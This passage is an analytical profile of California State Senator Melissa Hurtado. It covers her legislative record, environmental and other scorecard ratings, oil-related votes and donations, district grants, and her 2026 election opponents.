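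SB 661 was part of two legislative packages. The first was Hurtado's 2025 "Common Sense Plan," four bills on water management, floodplains, airports and antitrust (KERO, *Hurtado's 'Common Sense Plan' bills advance to California Assembly*). The second, described in her office's *Senator Hurtado Advances 2026 Valley Taxpayers Protection Plan* (2026), had ten bills on subjects including home energy upgrades, school safety and a 24-hour hunger hotline.

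Newsom signed three bills from the 2026 plan on September 30. Her office described them as a central part of her work on transparency and the protection of taxpayers' money. The plan had four bills under the heading of oversight, including SB 295, which she had dropped, so the three new laws are probably the others:

- SB 401 lets the state's political ethics commission extend filing deadlines for people in an area affected by an emergency.
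- SB 932 is meant to identify the people or companies that stand to benefit from a lawsuit.
- SB 1172 targets the often secret fees that consultants charge when companies and local governments agree to share tax revenue.

### Bill counts

The table gives a rough count of Hurtado's bills over four sessions, based on the California Target Book's list. It leaves out resolutions, proposed constitutional amendments and bills she only coauthored. The 2025–26 row combines the list's July 2026 figures with her office's later announcements.

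| Session | Bills introduced | Became law | Passed both houses but not known to be law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 28 | 9 | 2 |
| 2021–22 | 40 | 14 | 2 |
| 2023–24 | 29 | 9 | 2 |
| 2025–26 | 32 | At least 7 | At least 4 |

In the first three sessions, about a third of Hurtado's bills became law, and the share hardly changed between sessions. This is good evidence that she can regularly get bills through both houses. Whether a third is a high share depends on how other senators did with similar bills.

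The count is a much weaker guide to influence because it gives every law the same weight. SB 763 counts as one law, and so does SB 345, a 2025 measure on fees for firefighter training (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Three of the 14 laws from 2021–22 ratified gambling agreements with tribes. One of them, SB 910, made the Tejon tribe's casino in Kern County possible, according to Hurtado's office. It had a large local effect, but the governor negotiates such agreements and the Legislature only approves them. Coauthorship is an even weaker guide, since a legislator can add her name to a bill without doing much work on it. Hurtado has coauthored 376 bills and resolutions.

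A count of laws can also understate Hurtado's influence. SB 661 passed both houses but did not become law. SB 295 may have added to the pressure for some limit on pricing software, even though Aguiar-Curry's bill passed instead.

CalMatters credits Hurtado with 35 bills for the session, of which 10 passed, 13 failed and 12 are pending. Its total matches the 32 bills in the table plus three Senate resolutions. The "pending" figure is out of date because the two-year session has ended, and any bill that had not passed both houses died. To revive SB 295, Hurtado would have to introduce it as a new bill in the 2027–28 session.

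## Voting record, district funding and outside assessments

Outside groups judge Hurtado mainly by her votes on other legislators' bills. CalMatters calls her one of the most moderate Democrats in the Senate and says she ranks lowest among them on an environmental group's clean-energy scorecard, but it names neither the group nor the year.

### The environmental scorecards

The *2025 Environmental Justice Scorecard* from the California Environmental Justice Alliance, which campaigns for heavily polluted communities, gave Hurtado 66%, a D. She tied with Anna Caballero, Tim Grayson and Laura Richardson for the lowest score among Democratic senators. Nine other Democrats, including Mike McGuire, then the Senate's leader, scored only one point higher.

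Hurtado did somewhat better in Sierra Club California's *2024 Report Card* (2024). She sided with the club on seven of ten bills, for a score of 70%. Six other Democrats had the same score, and three senators whom the club listed as Democrats scored lower.

CalMatters may instead mean the scorecard that California Environmental Voters, or EnviroVoters, has published since 1973. If so, the claim almost certainly doesn't describe 2023, when Marie Alvarado-Gil, then still a Democrat, scored 1%, according to EnviroVoters' *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*. Senate Democrats averaged 82% in 2025, and EnviroVoters' *Call for Climate Justice Goes to Voicemail* named three legislators to that year's "Polluter Caucus," its list of the worst offenders. Hurtado was not among them, but she could still have scored low, since the group also considers what a legislator's voters want. It criticized Assemblymember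 Blanca Pacheco partly because her constituents support environmental action.

### How groups build their scores

Each group chooses which bills to score, often looking for ones that divide legislators. Sierra Club California followed 461 bills in 2024 but scored each senator on ten. It chose them partly by how much a vote would reveal about a legislator's commitment to the environment. CEJA used six bills, so each vote was worth almost 17 points.

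A scorecard can also be broader than its title. The votes listed on EnviroVoters' page for another senator, María Elena Durazo, include three on workers' right to organize and two on public financing of election campaigns.

Groups treat missed votes differently. Sierra Club California leaves out excused absences but counts it as a vote against when a senator is present and doesn't vote on a bill the club supports. The *2025 Legislative Scorecard* (2025) from OCBC, an Orange County business group, treats abstentions on bills the group supports as neutral. If a legislator votes for six of ten such bills, votes against one and abstains on three, counting the abstentions as opposition gives 60%, while leaving them out gives six out of seven, or 86%.

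In 2024, the Sierra Club opposed SB 1420, which sped up permits for hydrogen projects, and gave Hurtado the same credit for not voting on it as for voting no. She earned another point by voting against AB 98, a bill on where companies can build warehouses, which the club opposed as too weak. Seven of the eight Republican senators earned their only point on AB 98 and probably had other reasons for opposing it, so a score can show how often a senator agreed with a group but not why.

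Some groups adjust a legislator's score for things other than votes. CEJA adds points for work with affected communities and subtracts points for coauthoring a bill it opposes. EnviroVoters takes five points off any senator who accepted oil money in the past four years, according to its *How It Works*.

### Labor, progressive and conservative ratings

Hurtado's ratings vary widely on subjects other than the environment. CFT, a teachers' union, published the *2025 Legislative Scorecard* (2025). The progressive group Courage California publishes an annual "Courage Score," and *Endorsements Take Courage, Too*, an article in the Fresno newspaper Community Alliance, reported Hurtado's. The California Family Council, a conservative Christian group, rates legislators on what it calls biblical values.

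| Rating | Hurtado's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CFT, 2025 | 80% | Fourth in the Senate; McGuire had 50% |
| Sierra Club California, 2024 | 70% | Level with six other Democrats |
| Courage Score, reported by Community Alliance | 68% (D) | Caballero had 18% |
| CEJA, 2025 | 66% (D) | Joint lowest Senate Democrat |
| California Family Council, 2025 | 15% | Near the bottom, with McGuire and John Laird |

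The union's 80% score suggests that Hurtado is not on the right of her party on every issue, although it covers just ten votes, so one different vote would have moved it by ten points. The conservative rating is stronger evidence. The California Family Council put her in the same low-scoring group as Laird, one of only two senators who scored above 100% with CEJA, and cited votes on abortion, gender and parental rights. Hurtado's reputation as a moderate seems to come mostly from oil and agriculture, and on social questions she votes much like other Democrats.

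Reform California, a conservative group, gave every Democrat a failing grade in 2025, so its grades don't show whether Hurtado is more moderate or more liberal than other Democrats.

Hurtado's ratings from business groups probably depend on which votes each group selects. The California Chamber of Commerce grades legislators on bills it supports or opposes, according to Ballotpedia's *State legislative scorecards in California*. The Chamber led a coalition against her bill on pricing software, so a scorecard with many antitrust bills would make her look hostile to business. A scorecard made up of oil bills would make her look friendly to business.

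### Two votes on oil

Hurtado voted against AB 1866, a 2024 law that holds oil companies to their duty to clean up idle wells, which can leak. She was the only senator listed as a Democrat to vote no, according to Sierra Club California's record, though three other Democrats did not vote. One Republican, Scott Wilk, voted for it. She also opposed AB 3233, along with four others listed as Democrats. That bill confirmed that local governments can restrict or phase out oil and gas operations.

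Her position on SB 237 in 2025 was much more common. The law declares that Kern County's oil and gas ordinance satisfies the state's environmental review law. According to *California’s Major Wins and Losses for Climate, Clean Air, Toxics and Health*, by the environmental organization NRDC, this removes further review of individual permits and allows drilling permits to resume. NRDC and CEJA both opposed the bill, and CEJA warned of thousands of new wells a year near homes. Only eight of the 30 Senate Democrats took CEJA's side.

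Hurtado voted for the bill and also coauthored it. CEJA deducted a full point from her score for coauthoring it, and also deducted a point from Grayson, the bill's author. Without the deduction, Hurtado's score would have matched McGuire's.

Grayson argued that SB 237 would lower gas prices, a claim that EnviroVoters' *Is Your Lawmaker a Climate Champion?* called false. Hurtado's office presents the law as a service to Kern County, and its *Press Releases* page says the county's Board of Supervisors honored her for her leadership on it. The supervisors had a stake in the law because it put their own ordinance back into effect.

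There is also an electoral case for these votes. Democrats have an eight-point voter registration lead in District 16, but Donald Trump won it by nearly nine points in 2024, according to the San Joaquin Valley Sun's *Guillermo Gonzalez launches Senate challenge to Hurtado with GOP backing*. To win there, a Democrat needs support from some people who also vote Republican, many of whom live in oil-producing areas.

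### Oil money

Greenpeace USA's *Week 6 of Dirty Dems Campaign Highlights Failures of Bakersfield Legislators* (2025) accused Hurtado of voting to protect her donors' profits, even though her district has more than 11,000 idle wells. It reported that she had accepted $79,500 from the oil and gas industry since 2018, from donors including Chevron. Besides AB 1866, it cited her votes against limits on pollution from neighborhood drilling (SB 1137), stronger enforcement of oil and gas rules (AB 631) and a 2023 bill on cleaning up idle wells (AB 1167). Hurtado voted for a different AB 1167, from 2025, which stops utilities from charging customers for lobbying.

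Hurtado's votes are on record, but her motive is much harder to establish. Donors give to politicians who already agree with them, and a senator from Kern County has reasons to defend oil jobs without any donation. By EnviroVoters' count, 94% of Central Valley legislators have taken such donations. The $79,500 she received over about seven years is also small next to the $7 million that the candidates in her 2022 race raised.

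The California Independent Petroleum Association also paid $1,126 toward Hurtado's travel in 2022 and $1,700 for a trip to Newport Beach in December 2024, according to CalMatters' records. The Climate Registry paid $2,800 for her hotel at the 2023 United Nations climate conference. Legislators can legally accept these payments.

Greenpeace USA also exaggerated when it claimed that Hurtado had continuously received failing grades on every major environmental and progressive scorecard. Her 70% from the Sierra Club was an ordinary score for a Senate Democrat that year. Courage California, a partner in the "Dirty Dems" campaign, later left her off the "Hall of Shame" in its *11th Annual Courage Score*, which covered the 2025 session. That list included Democrats with scores as high as 66.

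Greenpeace USA had better support for its observation that Hurtado often votes no openly, while many of her colleagues avoid difficult votes. She sometimes misses difficult votes too. The California Senate Environmental Quality Committee's *Senate Committee Roll Calls* (2026) for July 1, 2026, lists two bills that passed 4 to 2, with every other Democrat in favor and both Republicans against. Hurtado had no recorded vote on either, though she voted for two less contested bills on the same sheet.

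### State money for the district

Hurtado campaigned for reelection mostly on her experience and funding for the district. "I'm the one who has the experience," she told KERO for *District 16 State Senate race heats up with multiple challengers* in May 2026. She listed funding for Bakersfield's airport, public safety, water and agriculture among her proudest accomplishments. In June she told KERO that she had succeeded in delivering "large amounts of money" because she focused on what the district needed.

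The Office of Senator Melissa Hurtado announced these local grants in the five weeks before the November election:

| Date in 2026 | Project | State money |
|---|---|---|
| September 29 | New city hall and emergency operations center, Kingsburg | $1 million |
| October 1 | Safety improvements at a park and other facilities, Lamont | $150,000 |
| October 7 | Family resource center for farmworkers, Delano | $2 million |
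| October 15 | Public health laboratory for the mosquito control district, Delano | $150,000 |
| October 20 | Mobile dental unit, Kern Medical | $2 million |

These total $5.3 million, or about $13 for each registered voter in the district. Such sums can matter a lot to a small town. Kingsburg, for example, is using its $1 million to turn a vacant insurance building into a city hall.

Hurtado's share of the credit is less clear. All of the figures come from her office, and other officials also play a part in state budget funding. Local officials ask for the money, Assembly members from the same area may press for the same project, both houses vote on the budget and the governor signs it. Her office wrote that she "secured" the Lamont money, but that she "joined" city leaders in Kingsburg to present a ceremonial check. She may well have had more say in 2026 than before, since she had become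 chair of a budget subcommittee.

Her office made similar claims in earlier years. It credited her with more than $7 million for child protection, wildfire prevention, Valley fever testing and airport expansion through AB 105, a budget bill. The Kern supervisors recognized her for this money and for SB 237 at the same time, which gives her claim at least some outside support. Her office also credited her with $1 million for police equipment and building maintenance in Avenal, a city in Kings County.

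### Her opponents in 2026

Guillermo Gonzalez, the Republican candidate, campaigned against regulation and the cost of living. He told KERO that voters "across the board" had the same complaints about affordability, regulations and the burden of government. His employer, Congressman David Valadao, blamed "out-of-touch Sacramento policies" for higher prices and fewer opportunities, in an endorsement published in the San Joaquin Valley Sun.

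Hurtado agrees that prices are too high but puts more of the blame on companies. "Families are paying more for less," she said in *Senator Hurtado’s Common-Sense Legislation Clears Key Legislative Hurdle*, in which her office promoted her bills as a way to lower prices and hold the powerful to account. Her antitrust law could help if it deters price fixing, but it doesn't address the regulatory costs that Gonzalez described. His criticism of her party over those costs was fair, since it has controlled the Legislature throughout her time there.

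Gonzalez was less convincing on water and oil. He called the Valley's water shortage "man-made" and said California should store more water and drill for its own oil instead of importing fuel. Hurtado had supported a new dam since 2018 and had coauthored SB 237, which became law eight months before he made these comments. His complaint about Sacramento bureaucrats who had never worked in a field or visited the Central Valley hardly fits Hurtado, a farmworkers' daughter from Sanger.

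KERO also reported that Gonzalez wanted more transparency from Hurtado. Hurtado's 2026 laws on lawsuit funding and tax-sharing deals require transparency from other people, not from her office.

Manpreet Kaur, the other Democrat, argued that working families needed stronger representation and that "business as usual" was no longer enough. She described families choosing between "a tank of gas and a gallon of milk" and said Bakersfield and the Valley were not getting their fair share. Hurtado's list of grants directly addresses the complaint about resources, but a few million dollars in grants cannot show whether the Valley gets a fair share of the state budget. Hurtado also told KERO that she listens to people whatever their party, and that progress is "not just up to me."

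On labor, Hurtado could point to her 80% score from the teachers' union. Kaur could have pointed to two bills on which Hurtado did not vote, according to Greenpeace USA. AB 257 set up a council on pay and conditions for fast-food workers, and AB 51 aimed to stop employers from forcing workers into private arbitration.
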